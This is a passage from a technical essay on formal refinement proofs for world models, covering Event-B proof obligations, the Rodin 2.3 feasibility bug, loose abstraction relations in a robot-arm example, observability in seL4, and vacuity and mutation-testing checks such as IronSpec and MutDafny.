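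A contradictory gluing invariant is especially harmful in Event-B because the prover can assume the invariant when proving the obligations for events. Anything follows from a contradiction, so all of these obligations hold automatically. The exception is initialisation, the event that sets the starting state. There is no earlier state in which the invariant could hold, so the prover can't assume it there, as Abrial and Hoang (2008) note in *Reference Card*. Initialisation has to establish the invariant, and no starting state can satisfy a contradictory one.

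An initialisation with no possible result can, in a sense, establish a contradictory invariant. Modellers call an action with no possible result "magic", because any claim about its result is vacuously true. A magic initialisation therefore establishes every invariant, including "false". The feasibility obligation catches this. Guard strengthening, convergence and deadlock freedom add nothing, since their proofs may assume the contradictory invariant.

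### The Rodin 2.3 bug

Rodin, the main software tool for Event-B, generates the proof obligations for a model and passes them to automatic provers. In version 2.3 it generated the wrong feasibility obligation. The Event-B wiki's *Revisiting Feasibility POs* describes a project with two models in which the provers proved every obligation automatically, although the new model had a false invariant. The developers reduced the example to two small models, M and N. A prime marks a value after an action:

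| | M (old) | N (new) |
|---|---|---|
| Variable | $v$ | $w$ |
| Invariant | $v = 1$ | $v = -(w \cdot w)$ |
| Initialisation | $v' = 1$ | $w' \cdot w' = -1$ |
| Witness | none | $v' = -(w' \cdot w')$ |

The witness is the modeller's statement of which old value matches the new one. In the game from the first section, it is the prover's reply. The variables are whole numbers, and no whole number has a square of $-1$, so N can't start. The two invariants can't both hold either, because together they require $w \cdot w = -1$.

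To show that N's initialisation is feasible, one should have to prove, without assuming anything about $w'$, that some $w'$ satisfies $w' \cdot w' = -1$. That is false, so the proof should fail. But Rodin 2.3 let the prover assume both M's initialisation, $v' = 1$, and the witness, $v' = -(w' \cdot w')$. Substituting one into the other gave this obligation, where the symbol $\vdash$ separates what the prover may assume from what it must prove:

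$$-(w' \cdot w') = 1 \;\; \vdash \;\; \exists w' : \; w' \cdot w' = -1$$

The assumption already provides a $w'$ with the required property, so the prover used that $w'$ to complete the proof. The prover's reasoning was correct, but the obligation was circular because it let the prover assume that a starting value existed to prove that one exists. With only one of the two assumptions, the obligation would have been unprovable.

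Neither assumption appears in the feasibility rule in Jean-Raymond Abrial's book on Event-B, or in early versions of Rodin. A code change on 9 January 2007 introduced both. It was meant to let modellers reuse their proof that the old action was feasible when proving that the new one was. A witness describes how to get an old value from a new one, and an Event-B obligation checks that this is possible. But the feasibility proof used the witness to get a new value from an old one, and no obligation checked that. Abrial and Hoang's card, written the year after the change, gives the sound rule, which allows only the axioms, the invariants and the event's guard as assumptions.

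The developers could either keep the witness and add an obligation to show that it also works from old to new, or remove it from the feasibility obligation. They chose to remove it because only feasibility used the witness in that direction, so a new obligation didn't seem worthwhile. A modeller who needs the witness can still state it during the proof and show that it is reversible. Assuming M's initialisation was also a problem, because in general an old action may depend on old guards, and the proof that those guards hold can itself rely on witnesses. The developers concluded that the old action could stay as an assumption only where no witness for an event's parameters mentions a value after the step. They found both assumptions in another obligation, which checks that expressions in an action are well defined (for example, that nothing divides by zero), and decided to correct that one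 as well.

The Event-B wiki's *Rodin Platform 2.4 Release Notes* list the initialisation bug as fixed. Version 2.4 came out on 31 January 2012, five years after the faulty change. The notes also warn that unknown soundness problems could remain. Developers who base a refinement gate on such a tool are trusting both the program that generates the proof obligations and the provers.

### New models with few or no behaviours

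Even with the feasibility check, a modeller can openly remove behaviour by giving an event the guard "false". Such an event can never occur, just like one with a magic action, but it is feasible because feasibility applies only when the guard holds. It also satisfies guard strengthening, because false is the strongest possible guard. Hallerstede notes in *On the Purpose of Event-B Proof Obligations* that such an event can refine any abstract event. Boiten similarly notes that a whole system in which nothing can ever happen is an acceptable refinement if the only concern is that nothing bad happens.

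In the arm example, a new model that starts at $x = 8$ and has no steps refines the old model under the exact relation and satisfies the safety-preservation condition. The two-metre guarantee is correct for this model, but the model is wrong because people in the workshop move.

This matters more for world models than for software. The computer scientist Cousot describes Event-B refinement as reducing a system's nondeterminism, or settling choices that the old model left open. A programmer can do this because the program will behave as written, but a modeller can't decide how a person will move. A modeller who removes a behaviour is making an assumption about the world that the refinement proof doesn't test.

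Deadlock freedom rules out the model with no steps, but a model that can only stay at $x = 8$ forever still meets all four obligations. Its step refines the old event, since $d$ may stay the same, so the step isn't a new event and convergence doesn't apply.

Hallerstede gives a stronger condition that applies to each event separately. Whenever an old event can occur, the new model must be able to continue with the event that refines it or with another from a chosen list. If the old model had a separate event for approaching, the motionless model would fail, because the person could approach at $d = 4$ in the old model. The result also depends on which events are listed. At $x = 7$ the old model can go from 3 metres to 2 in one step, while the confined version needs two half-metre steps. The confined version would fail unless the list included the half-metre step that leaves $d$ unchanged.

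The strictest form, with no list, also conflicts with convergence. Boiten explains that skip is always possible, so an event that refines it would also always have to be possible, and could therefore keep occurring forever. Event-B avoids this by requiring only that the new model not get stuck where the old one could continue.

Stock and colleagues' checker also checks for old behaviour that the new model has lost. For finite models that meet certain conditions on determinism, passing the check means that every sequence of events in the old model has an equivalent in the new one. A gate with this requirement would reject the motionless model. It would also reject some correct updates, such as one made after the workshop installs a barrier that keeps people at least three metres away.

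When a refined model loses behaviour, the error may be in the old model. In the railway case study, the checker found that the refined model allowed fewer combinations of routes than the old one. The researchers decided that the old model had been too permissive and corrected it, which reduced it from 81 states to 56.

### Old models that already allowed everything

The more an old model allows, the easier it is to refine. Suppose the old arm model had let $d$ take any value from 0 to 5 and jump freely between these values. The unconfined version would then refine it under the exact relation, because the old model could match any step. But the old model could also have reached $d = 0$, so there would have been no proof of the two-metre requirement to carry over. This failure can't occur on its own if someone has proved the requirement about the old model.

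The risk is with requirements that nobody proved. Suppose the old model keeps $d$ between 2 and 5 but allows jumps of any size. Its safety proof is still sound. A new model in which the person can get from $x = 11$ to $x = 4$ in one step refines it under the exact relation, so the two-metre guarantee carries over. But if the arm needs time to brake, the speed of approach also matters, and the old model never restricted it. An engineer who knows only that the new model refines a verified one could easily assume that someone has checked the speed.

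None of the four obligations rules this out. Feasibility concerns only the new model, and convergence concerns only new events. Guard strengthening is trivial when the old event is always possible. Deadlock freedom requires that some event always be possible in the new model, which is true here. If the developers need a limit on speed, they have to prove it directly for the new model, because nothing from the old proof carries over.

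## When a loose relation does no harm

One could object that it shouldn't matter whether an abstraction relation is loose, because the relation is only a tool for constructing proofs. Whether one model refines another is a fact about the two models, so a refinement proved with a loose relation is just as true as one proved with an exact relation.

A loose relation does no harm if the two models share an observation, meaning something they must agree on that isn't derived from the relation. Software usually has such an observation, and world models sometimes do, but an update to a world model can remove it.

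### Refinement defined by what an observer can see

In the theory of He and colleagues, a data type has hidden states, operations on those states, an initialisation that turns a visible state into a hidden one, and a finalisation that turns a hidden state back into a visible one. A complete program runs the initialisation, some combination of operations, and then the finalisation, so its user sees only the visible states at the start and end. The new type refines the old one if every complete program gives only results with the new type that it could also give with the old one, a definition that doesn't mention an abstraction relation.

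De Roever's *Data Refinement* gives the example of a program that adds a number $x$ to a set and later sets $y$ to any member of the set. A second version appends $x$ to a list and later sets $y$ to the first item. The variables $x$ and $y$ are visible, while the set and the list are hidden. The second version refines the first because the first item of the list is always a member of the corresponding set.

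There are infinitely many such programs, just as a model has infinitely many runs. Instead of checking them all, simulation checks one condition for the initialisation, one for each operation and one for the finalisation. To check the operations one at a time, the prover needs a relation between hidden states, because the visible values of $x$ and $y$ don't determine what a later step may put into $y$. Here the relation could be that the list and the set have the same elements. This relation makes the induction work, but correctness means refinement, and forward simulation is only a technique for proving it.

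Forward simulation can fail even when the refinement holds. In another of de Roever's examples, the old system chooses between two outcomes at its first step and the new system chooses at its second. An observer sees the same possible results from both. But the prover has to pick one of the old system's branches at the first step, before the new system has chosen, and the new system can then choose the other outcome. De Roever and his colleagues therefore use a second kind of simulation, which works in the opposite direction, and prove that the two together are enough for every true refinement.

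The older method VDM used an abstraction function, which ideally reached every old state. In the theory of He and colleagues, the relation needn't be a function or reach every old state, and the soundness theorem still holds. So any relation that meets all the conditions, including the one on finalisation, proves a true refinement.

### Adding a distance report to the robot arm

The universal relation could pass because the arm models have no finalisation. Derrick and Boiten describe the same situation in Z, a specification language, in *Relational Concurrent Refinement Part III*. They give a data type with no inputs or outputs only one possible visible state, so the finalisation condition always holds. Refinement then compares only the sequences of operations each type can perform. The arm models have only one kind of step, so their sequences differ only in length. The universal relation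 therefore proves that the old model can take as many steps as the new one, which is true but has nothing to do with distance.

Now suppose that both models must report the same distance in whole metres. The old model reports $d$ and the new one reports $\lfloor x/2 \rfloor$. In general, if $o_{\text{new}}$ and $o_{\text{old}}$ give each state's report, there is a third obligation:

$$\forall (x, d) \in R : \;\; o_{\text{new}}(x) = o_{\text{old}}(d)$$

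With this obligation, the induction over whole runs proves the stronger conclusion that the old model can produce every sequence of reports that the new model can. The relation $R$ doesn't appear in that conclusion.

The loose relations for the arm all fail the new obligation:

| Relation | Number of pairs | Pairs with equal reports | A pair that fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 8 | 8 | none |
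| Tolerant | 22 | 8 | $x = 2$ reports 1, $d = 2$ reports 2 |
| Universal | 48 | 8 | $x = 0$ reports 0, $d = 2$ reports 2 |
| Constant map to 2 | 12 | 2 | $x = 0$ reports 0, $d = 2$ reports 2 |
| Flag-dependent map | 20 | 10 | $x = 0$ with the flag on reports 0, $d = 2$ reports 2 |

For the models without a flag, only the eight pairs of the exact relation satisfy the obligation, so every acceptable relation is a subset of the exact one. No relation works for the one-metre version, because it can reach $x = 3$, where it reports one metre, and the old model never reports that value.

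The safety-preservation condition now holds automatically. "At least two metres" is a statement about the report, and related states have the same report, so if the old state is safe, the new one is too. *Theory Refinement*, a set of machine-checked definitions and proofs for the proof assistant Isabelle, contains the general result. One of its definitions has only the start and step obligations. A second also requires related states to agree on their observations, and the theorem about observable behaviour needs this one. *Theory Refinement* calls a property "observable" if any two states with the same observation either both have it or both lack it, and these properties carry over.

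A relation can meet the third obligation and still be very loose. Suppose the models report only whether the person is at least two metres away. For the confined version, take the relation that pairs every $x$ from 4 to 11 with every old state. It has 32 pairs, four times as many as the exact relation, and doesn't connect a reading with any particular distance. But both states in each pair report "yes", so the proof correctly shows that the confined version always reports "yes", which is all that a proof using the exact relation would show.

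### What the observation leaves out

The coarser report, a "yes" or "no", doesn't show how fast the person approaches. Daum, Billing and Klein point out in *Concerned with the Unprivileged* that the strength of a refinement theorem depends on how much is observable, and that with only one possible observation the theorem is meaningless. A property carries over only if the developers can express it in terms of what is observable.

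Daum and colleagues encountered this limit in seL4, a small operating-system kernel with about 8,700 lines of C. Its correctness proof took about 11 person-years and connects the C code to an abstract specification through an intermediate one. At first, the observable state included the processor's registers and the memory assigned to user programs, but almost nothing about the kernel's own records, such as the page tables that determine which memory a program can use. One of the state relations was deliberately weak, which did no harm to the original theorem because that theorem was about registers and user memory. But Daum and colleagues wanted to prove facts about the kernel's records in the abstract specification and carry them down to the lower levels, which the original theorem didn't allow.

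The researchers made the whole abstract state observable. Related states then had to agree on everything in the abstract specification, so each lower-level state could have at most one abstract counterpart. The existing relation did not meet this requirement, even with the invariants the team had already proved. One reason was that the abstract specification stored memory permissions as sets of rights that could include "Grant", which has no meaning for memory, so {Read} and {Read, Grant} both described read-only memory. They changed the specification to use a single form for each permission and proved that the kernel keeps to it.

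Deciding what is observable is therefore part of designing the proof. The seL4 developers "chose" to base the observable state on the abstract state, according to a comment in one of their proof files, Proofcraft's *Abstract datatype for the executable specification* (2023).

Sometimes developers want the relation itself. In *retire old obsolete ADT refinement phrasing*, Klein (2015) explains that he removed one observation-based theorem from the seL4 proofs because, although it was "nicely concise for a paper", the practical value was in a much stronger statement about corresponding states. When engineers use such a statement to transfer results, the relation is part of their claim, so the objection that it is only a proof device no longer applies.

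### When the two models share no observation

He Jifeng and colleagues assume that the old and new types have the same visible state space. That is usually reasonable for software, because the rest of the program already determines what is visible. But a world-model update can change the vocabulary, so the old and new models may not share a visible state space.

Suppose the workshop replaces the distance sensor with a ceiling camera. The new model divides the floor into numbered tiles, and its state is the number of the tile where the person is standing. It has no variable for distance, so $d \geq 2$ has no meaning in it until someone specifies which tiles correspond to which distances. The abstraction relation supplies this correspondence, which gives the old safety terms their meaning in the new model. If the relation pairs a tile with too many distances, the proof supports a weaker claim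 about the workshop, and there is no separate distance report to expose the mistake.

*Theory Refinement* allows observations to change through a "mediator function", which translates each new observation into an old one. But if the author of the update also writes this function, the loose relations can pass again. The author could translate every tile as "2 metres" and use the constant map as the abstraction relation, and any new model would then meet all three obligations. The theorem would still be correct, because every translated report would be "2 metres" and the old model allows that sequence.

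Rules about the form of the translation help somewhat. Boiten and Derrick (1998), in *IO-refinement in Z*, note that ordinary refinement in Z allows almost unlimited changes to state variables but none to the types of inputs and outputs. They wanted to relax the restriction on inputs and outputs, for example to let a developer add an output that confirms success. They allow an output to change provided one can still reconstruct the original output from the new one.

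Boiten (2004), in *Input/Output Abstraction of State Based Systems*, gives the example of a kingdom's treasury. When the king raises a tax, the treasurer receives the new balance, while the king learns only whether it has increased. A developer may remove the king's report because its value follows from the treasurer's. In general, Boiten requires the translation from old outputs to new ones to be total (every old output has a translation) and injective (no new output stands for two different old ones).

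For the arm, the first requirement excludes the constant translation, which leaves 3, 4 and 5 metres without a counterpart. The second excludes a translation in which every new report could stand for every old distance. But the flag-dependent map meets both requirements if the new model reports the flag with its reading. Every old distance has a translation with the flag off, and each new report stands for exactly one old distance. The requirements exclude translations that lose information from the old reports but still allow false ones, such as one that gives "2 metres" for a person who is touching the arm.

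### Sensor readings and shared variables

The workshop could leave the old sensor running next to the camera. Both models could then predict its reading, a shared observation that nobody invented for the proof. The new model would have to specify what the sensor shows when the person stands on each tile. People can test that by standing on the tile and looking at the display, which is much easier than judging an abstraction relation.

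Even so, the reading must determine whether the person is safe. Suppose the sensor shows 2 metres whenever it is calibrating, and the half-metre model with the flag predicts this correctly. The flag-dependent map then pairs states with identical readings, so it meets the third obligation even though nobody has written a false translation. The person can still walk up to the arm during calibration. In the terms of *Theory Refinement*, "at least two metres away" is not observable, because $x = 0$ and $x = 4$ produce the same reading while the flag is on. The proof guarantees that the sensor never shows less than 2 metres, but not that the person is at least that far away.

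Event-B has another intermediate case, in which several components share a variable. Poppleton, in *The composition of Event-B models*, describes a method for splitting a large model into components, refining them separately and putting the refined components back together. A variable that only one component uses is internal, and its developers have considerable freedom in how they refine it. A variable that two components use is external. Both teams must replace an external variable $v$ with the same new variable $w$, and they must use the same function to connect the two:

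$$v = h(w)$$

The function $h$ lets the refined components fit together again, because both teams interpret the shared variable in the same way. Some accounts don't allow external variables to change at all, although Poppleton notes that this is only to simplify the presentation.

A refinement gate could treat distance as an external variable and fix $h(x) = \lfloor x/2 \rfloor$ for every proof that involves the half-metre sensor. Whoever writes an update could then choose the rest of the relation freely without changing what "two metres" means. Loose relations can also be functions, so the protection comes from fixing $h$ in advance and using it in more than one place. If a second team maintains a display that shows the distance to people in the workshop, a constant $h(x) = 2$ would make the display always show 2, and the team would probably notice.

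### Computing the largest relation from fixed labels

If both models are finite and have labelled states, a program can find the largest relation that pairs only states with the same label and meets the step obligation, so nobody needs to write the relation by hand.

The union of all such relations is itself such a relation, and so it is the largest one. Each pair in the union belongs to one of the relations, and the old model's replies to new steps from that pair stay within that relation, so they also stay within the union. Checking the largest relation is enough to decide whether any such relation meets the start obligation. Adding pairs can only help meet that obligation, so if the largest relation fails it, every smaller one fails too.

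*Correcting a Space-Efficient Simulation Algorithm* defines simulation so that related states must have equal labels. In *The Reachable Simulation Problem*, Ganty, Manini and Ranzato use a more general initial relation to limit which pairs the simulation may contain. The usual algorithm starts with all the allowed pairs and repeatedly removes any pair for which the new model has a step that the old model can't match.

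In the arm example, every state is labelled "safe" or "unsafe", and a state in the new model is safe when $x \geq 4$. All four old states are safe, so the algorithm starts with 32 pairs, one for each combination of $x$ from 4 to 11 and $d$ from 2 to 5. In the confined version it removes none of them, because the old model can always stay where it is. The largest relation therefore contains all 32 pairs, and it meets the start obligation. It is loose, but this does no harm because the labels already exclude every unsafe reading.

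In the one-metre version, $x = 4$ can step to $x = 3$, which has no safe counterpart, so the algorithm removes the four pairs that contain $x = 4$. The step from 5 to 4 then has no match, so the algorithm removes the pairs with $x = 5$, and so on up to $x = 11$. After eight rounds no pairs remain and the start obligation fails. Therefore, no relation that respects the labels would work.

With only two labels, the computation just checks the new model's safety from scratch, because every old state is safe and the old model can always stay in its current state. With more detailed labels, the result also depends on other features of the old model, such as its limit on speed. For example, a version of the new model might keep $x$ between 4 and 11 but let it jump to any value in that range in one step. This version passes with the labels "safe" and "unsafe". If the labels are whole metres, the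 algorithm begins with the eight pairs of the exact relation and removes all of them in the first round. A jump from $x = 11$ to $x = 4$, for instance, would require the old model to go from 5 metres to 2 in a single step, which exceeds its speed limit.

Henzinger, Henzinger and Kopke (1995, *Computing simulations on finite and infinite graphs*) gave an algorithm that runs in time proportional to $mn$ on a graph with $n$ states and $m$ steps. To compare two models, one can put them side by side in one graph. With a million states and ten million steps in total, $mn$ is $10^{13}$, which is a lot of computation but feasible.

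Infinite models are harder. Ganty and colleagues describe a system for which the usual algorithm would have to remove infinitely many pairs and would never finish. Their own algorithm alternates between exploring reachable states and removing pairs. It finishes on this example because the reachable states fall into only finitely many groups that behave differently. But they prove that no algorithm can solve the reachable version of the problem for every infinite system.

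The program that computes the relation doesn't have to be correct. The proof checker can check the computed relation against the same obligations as a handwritten one, so a faulty program can block a good update but can't get a bad one accepted. The labels must be correct, but the checker can't confirm that they are, so the person who proposes the update shouldn't be free to set them.

### Proving safety again for the new model

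A gate can also avoid the relation by requiring a new safety proof. The verification-preserving model updates of Fulton and Platzer work this way. Their models have the form

$$\text{init} \rightarrow [\{\text{ctrl}; \text{plant}\}^*]\, \text{safe}$$

This means that if the system starts in a state that satisfies "init", then "safe" holds after any number of rounds, each a control decision followed by physical motion. An update changes a formula like this and its proof script. The theorem prover checks the new proof in full, so it doesn't matter how the new model relates to the old one.

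Fulton and Platzer describe their updates as preserving the original model's safety properties, but their formal definition requires only that the new script prove the new formula. The new formula need not contain the old "safe" or anything at least as strong. Taken literally, the definition would allow an update that replaces "safe" with "true", which is provable for any controller in any environment.

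Their safety theorem closes this gap by assuming that one of the candidate models is accurate and that its formula ends in "safe", the same property the theorem guarantees for the running system. In the definition of an accurate model, the starting condition, the controller and the physics all have a subscript for the particular model, but "safe" does not. If an update had weakened the property in the accurate model, the assumption would fail and the theorem would guarantee nothing. Somebody still has to check the assumption, because the definition of an update doesn't enforce it.

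The updates that Fulton and Platzer supply are more careful than the definition requires. One learns a model of the physics from data and takes the desired safety constraint as a separate input. Another makes a stationary obstacle move in a circle, and changes the controller so that wherever the robot had to keep away from the obstacle's position, it must now keep away from the whole circle. This is stricter than necessary, since the obstacle is at only one point on the circle at a time.

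A new safety proof for the workshop's camera model would still depend on a correct list of the tiles at least two metres from the arm.

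## How to detect a vacuous refinement proof

A proof checker checks whether a proof is valid, but not whether the same proof would also succeed for a dangerous model. That requires separate tests. Hardware engineers have used such tests since the late 1990s in model checking, where a program explores every state of a model to check whether a stated property holds.

### Vacuity in model checking

Suppose the property is "every request is eventually granted", and the system never receives a request, perhaps because someone connected the wrong input. The model checker correctly reports that the property holds, but the engineers learn nothing about how the system handles requests.

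Beer and colleagues published the first automatic test for such cases in 1997 and a fuller account in 2001. As Grumberg explains in *Symbolic Trajectory Evaluation (STE)*, they counted a pass as vacuous if some part of the property could be replaced by any other formula without changing the verdict. There are infinitely many formulas to try, but here it is enough to replace "granted" with "false", the hardest condition to meet. The property then becomes "every request is followed by something impossible", which holds only if there are no requests. If the system still passes, the original pass was vacuous.

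If the changed property fails, the model checker produces a counterexample, which is a run containing a request. The original property holds in every run, so the system grants that request. Such a run is an interesting witness, which engineers can read to see how the system satisfies the property.

Beer and colleagues' method covered a restricted class of properties. Kupferman and Vardi, in *Vacuity detection in temporal model checking*, extended it to a much richer language and examined formulas in finer detail. Purandare and Somenzi, in *Vacuum Cleaning CTL Formulae*, objected that this work didn't address whether the extra detail was practical or useful. They describe vacuity detection as a search for properties that hold and would still hold if made stricter. Ben-David, Copty and colleagues, in *Vacuity in practice*, point out that some definitions of vacuity need algorithms that take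 a lot of computation, and that engineers don't regard every vacuous pass as a problem. A user can therefore wait a long time for a result of no interest.

*Bounded Loops* (2026), a paper on the software that runs AI agents, reports that commercial model checkers now routinely check for vacuity after a pass. It adds that no equivalent check exists for the commands and test suites that usually decide whether an agent has finished its task.

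The tests described here adapt Beer and colleagues' idea to refinement and are not established procedures. With the universal relation, the proof uses no fact about the new model, so the new model is the part that doesn't affect the verdict. One can test for this by replacing the new model with the most permissive one possible, which can start in any state and step from any state to any other. Extra starting states and steps only add cases to the start and step obligations, so a relation that passes with this model passes with every model that has the same states.

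The universal relation and the constant map both pass this test, which shows that they are vacuous. The tolerant relation fails because $x = 0$ has no counterpart, so the test doesn't reveal its weakness, since it detects only relations that accept everything.

### Hidden vacuity

Tzoref and Grumberg (2006), in *Automatic Refinement and Vacuity Detection for Symbolic Trajectory Evaluation*, found a kind of vacuity that the usual signs don't reveal. They studied symbolic trajectory evaluation, a method of checking circuits by simulation in which a wire can be 0, 1 or "unknown". Unknown values keep the calculation small. An engineer specifies assumptions about some wires and requirements on others. If the simulation shows that an assumption contradicts the circuit, it marks the wire with a fourth value, so the engineer knows that the check was vacuous.

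Unknown values can hide the contradiction. In Tzoref and Grumberg's example, two inputs are 0, so an internal wire can be 1 only if a third input is both 1 and 0. The engineer's assumption that the wire is 1 can therefore never hold. But the simulation treats the third input as unknown, which makes the wire unknown too, so it accepts the assumption. It then reports a counterexample that no real run of the circuit could produce. If the engineer had written the opposite requirement, the circuit would have passed, but that result would also have been vacuous.

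One way to detect a vacuous proof is to search for a real run that satisfies the assumptions and to which at least one requirement applies. Such a run serves as a witness that the proof is not vacuous, and if none exists, the proof is vacuous. The search is necessary only when the assumptions concern internal wires, since an engineer can set the inputs to any values.

A refinement proof can be vacuous in a similar way. The step obligation covers every pair in the relation, including pairs that no run of the two models reaches.

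### Whether the relation can hold, and whether runs reach it

The most basic check is whether at least one pair satisfies the relation. *Existence Proof Obligations for Constraints, Properties and Invariants in Atelier B* (Ruíz Barradas, Burdy and Déharbe, 2020) addresses this for a tool that supports Event-B and the older B method. An existence proof shows that the invariants later proofs assume don't contradict each other.

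A gate can also look for contradictions by trying to prove something that should be unprovable. *KaPilot* (2026), a system in which language models write specifications for Rust programs, adds the requirement "false" to a specification that has passed. Verification should then fail. *Beyond LLM Judge* (2026), which concerns the translation of mathematics into formal language, replaces a theorem's conclusion with an arbitrary statement and checks whether the proof still compiles. A theorem about the zeros of the Fresnel integrals prompted this check. Its translation back into ordinary language had passed as faithful, but a review of the proof found that two of the theorem's assumptions contradicted each other.

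The equivalent check for refinement replaces the goal of the step obligation, that $(x', d')$ is in $R$, with "false". This would have exposed the contradictory invariant behind the Rodin bug, but it doesn't expose a loose relation. *VerusEval* (2026) notes that verification is vacuous if a program's precondition is never true or its postcondition is always true. The universal relation resembles the always-true postcondition because it contains every pair.

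The next check is to find which related pairs the models reach. A program can do this by running both models side by side, beginning with related starting states and following matched steps. It reaches all eight pairs for the confined version and the exact relation, but only $(8, 4)$ for the model that starts at $x = 8$ and never moves. The other seven pairs never occur in that model, which is a good reason to question it. *State Space Coverage Analyses*, part of the manual for ProB, a tool that explores Event-B models, describes a related analysis. After an exhaustive search, the analysis can detect vacuous guards, such as "false" on an event that can never occur.

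People can also inspect matched runs, much as hardware engineers read interesting witnesses. In *Refinement-Animation for Event-B*, Hallerstede, Leuschel and Plagge extended ProB so that a user can step through a model and all its more abstract versions at once. They tried it on a lift model with 14 levels of detail and found that the lift could no longer move from a certain level of detail on. The doors still opened and the buttons still worked, so a search for deadlocks would not have found the problem.

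Loose relations are harder to spot this way. Suppose the person walks from $x = 11$ to $x = 4$ in half-metre steps. Under the exact relation, the matching old distances are 5, 5, 4, 4, 3, 3, 2 and 2. The universal relation also allows this match, and one where the old distance is 2 throughout. If the tool displays the first match, the universal relation looks exact. Checking reachability doesn't help either, because in the unconfined version the models reach all of the universal relation's 48 pairs.

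### Comparing the counterparts of safe and unsafe states

A reviewer who knows that some new states are safe and others are unsafe can check whether the two groups have different counterparts. Under the exact relation they do, because the unsafe readings have none. Under the tolerant relation, $d = 2$ is a counterpart of both the unsafe readings 2 and 3 and the safe readings 4 to 7. Safe and unsafe states also share counterparts under the universal relation, the constant map and the flag-dependent map, so the check detects all four faulty relations.

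However, a relation can keep safe and unsafe states apart and still be wrong. Consider this function:

$$g(x) = \begin{cases} 3 & \text{if } x < 4 \\ 2 & \text{if } x \geq 4 \end{cases}$$

No old state is now a counterpart of both a safe and an unsafe reading, yet the unconfined version passes with $g$. When the person comes dangerously close, in the step from $x = 4$ to $x = 3$, the old model matches the step by moving from 2 metres to 3, which records that the person has moved away. It matches the step back by returning to 2 metres.

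The safety-preservation condition rejects $g$ because $g$ pairs $x = 0$ with $d = 3$, which is safe. A gate should therefore check that condition directly whenever it has a definition of "safe". The comparison is more useful for differences that nobody has turned into a requirement yet. In the two-buffer example, it would show that, on the public machine, a number in slot A has the same counterparts as the same number in slot C. A reviewer could notice this before anyone had written down that slot C must stay empty.

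### Why changing the relation is an imperfect test

Another test is to damage the relation on purpose and see whether the proof fails. The most drastic way is to delete all its clauses, which leaves the universal relation. For the robot arm, a gate that requires only the start and step obligations will accept the universal relation even if the original was exact, so the test reveals a weakness in the gate, not in the original relation.

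The result is more informative if the gate also requires safety preservation. The gutted relation then fails unless the definition of "safe" includes every new state, and a definition that broad needs review.

Smaller changes, such as adding or deleting a clause, are harder to interpret because the relation occurs twice in the step obligation, once as an assumption and once as the goal. Deleting a clause can therefore make the proof easier or harder. In "every request is eventually granted", by contrast, "granted" occurs only once, so it is clear which replacement makes the property hardest to satisfy.

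For example, adding the pair $(11, 2)$ to the exact relation breaks the proof for the confined version. From $x = 11$ the new model can step to $x = 10$, whose only counterpart is $d = 5$, and the old model can't get from 2 to 5 in one step. The old model can still match every run if $x = 11$ is paired with $d = 5$, but the step obligation must also hold for the extra pair.

ProB's *Constraint Based Checking* describes a similar situation. The tool searches for a step from a state that satisfies the invariant to one that violates it. The first state may be unreachable, so the violation would not happen in any run. Even then, the B proof rules can't prove the model correct until someone changes the model.

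So a proof that fails after a change isn't evidence that the original relation was strict. The tolerant relation is weak, but adding $(11, 2)$ to it also breaks the proof, for much the same reason.

### Mutation testing of specifications

Software developers test their tests by planting small faults, called mutations, in a program and checking that some test fails. *IronSpec* (Goldweber, Yu and colleagues, 2024) applies this idea to formal specifications. The paper mentions a double-spending flaw that Notional Finance found in January 2022 in a verified smart contract already in use. Part of the specification was vacuous, so the proof would also have passed for a faulty program.

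IronSpec leaves the program alone and makes one small change at a time to the specification, such as replacing $\leq$ with $<$. For a requirement on the program's results, it then filters the changed versions in three passes:

1. It discards any version that is no stricter than the original, since a program that meets the original would meet that one as well.
2. It discards any version that is vacuous.
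3. It reruns the full proof with each remaining version and keeps those for which the proof still passes.

Each surviving version shows that the program meets a stricter specification than the one its developers wrote. A person then has to decide whether the developers left the gap on purpose.

IronSpec also has a sanity checker, which flags specifications that ignore some of the input or output, and a method for writing short proofs about particular cases. For example, one such proof might show that a sorting program's specification rejects an output with a number missing.

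Goldweber and colleagues tried these tools on 14 specifications, six of them from real verified systems. They found ten errors spread across all six real systems, and the developers confirmed them. The sanity checker gave the first sign of five of these errors. Two of the five were in an Amazon encryption library, where the specification would have allowed the encryption method to return a single zero byte whatever the input. In total, 61 mutations survived, of which the researchers judged 13 to be false alarms. The slowest run took 191 minutes on a cluster of 21 servers.

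Three of the errors are especially relevant to world models because they were in a model of the environment for QBFT, a protocol that lets computers agree on a shared record even if some of them are malicious. One error restricted the malicious computers too much, and the other two gave them too much freedom. These errors offset each other, so the safety proof passed. When the researchers removed the unjustified restriction, the proof failed, and they found a sequence of events that violated the safety property. No mutation of the safety property itself had survived.

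A gate can't apply IronSpec's first filter to an abstraction relation, because a looser relation doesn't always make the proof easier. It can apply the filter to the definition of "safe", which occurs only in the conclusion of the safety-preservation condition. For example, the engineer who forgot to convert the unit wrote $x \geq 2$ instead of $x \geq 4$. With the exact relation, the stricter $x > 2$ also passes, because every reading that has a counterpart is at least 4. This surviving mutation could help a reviewer find the mistake.

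With the tolerant relation, however, $x > 2$ fails because $x = 2$ has a safe counterpart, so no warning appears even though both the relation and the definition are wrong. Goldweber and colleagues acknowledge this limit in their setting, where a faulty program that exactly fits a faulty specification may leave no surviving mutations.

Amaral, Mendes and Campos (2025), in *MutDafny*, mutate the program instead and leave the specification alone. If a damaged program still passes verification, the specification may be too weak to exclude the damage. They generated 118,458 mutations of 794 programs written in Dafny. On average, the specifications of a program caught 82% of its valid mutations. The researchers then spent eight hours examining 284 survivors:

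| Result of the examination | Surviving mutations |
|---|---|
| Pointed to a weak specification | 77 |
| Behaved exactly like the original program | 157 |
| Unclear | 50 |

The 77 mutations came from only five weak specifications. Three of these were for methods that should find all the elements with some property, such as being in both of two lists, but the specifications would have accepted an empty answer.

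The share of mutations that a specification catches is a rough guide to its strength. *Spec-Harness* (2026) gives the example of a method that swaps upper and lower case. An empty specification caught 9% of the mutations, one written by a language model caught 36%, and an exact one caught 94%. These scores rank the three specifications correctly, but they don't show which part of a specification to repair.

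### Updates that the gate should reject

In a refinement proof, the new model takes the place of the program, so applying the method of Amaral and colleagues means changing the new model and keeping the relation. Most changes to a world model are harmless and a gate should accept them, so the useful changes are those that make the model hazardous. A tester can confirm that a changed model is hazardous by finding one run that reaches an unsafe state, which is usually much easier than proving that no such run exists.

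*Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations Using LLMs* (2026) uses a similar test for programs. After a language model's solution has passed, the test runs prepared examples that the Dafny verifier should reject, one at a time. If the verifier accepts one, the language model receives the resulting error message and tries again.

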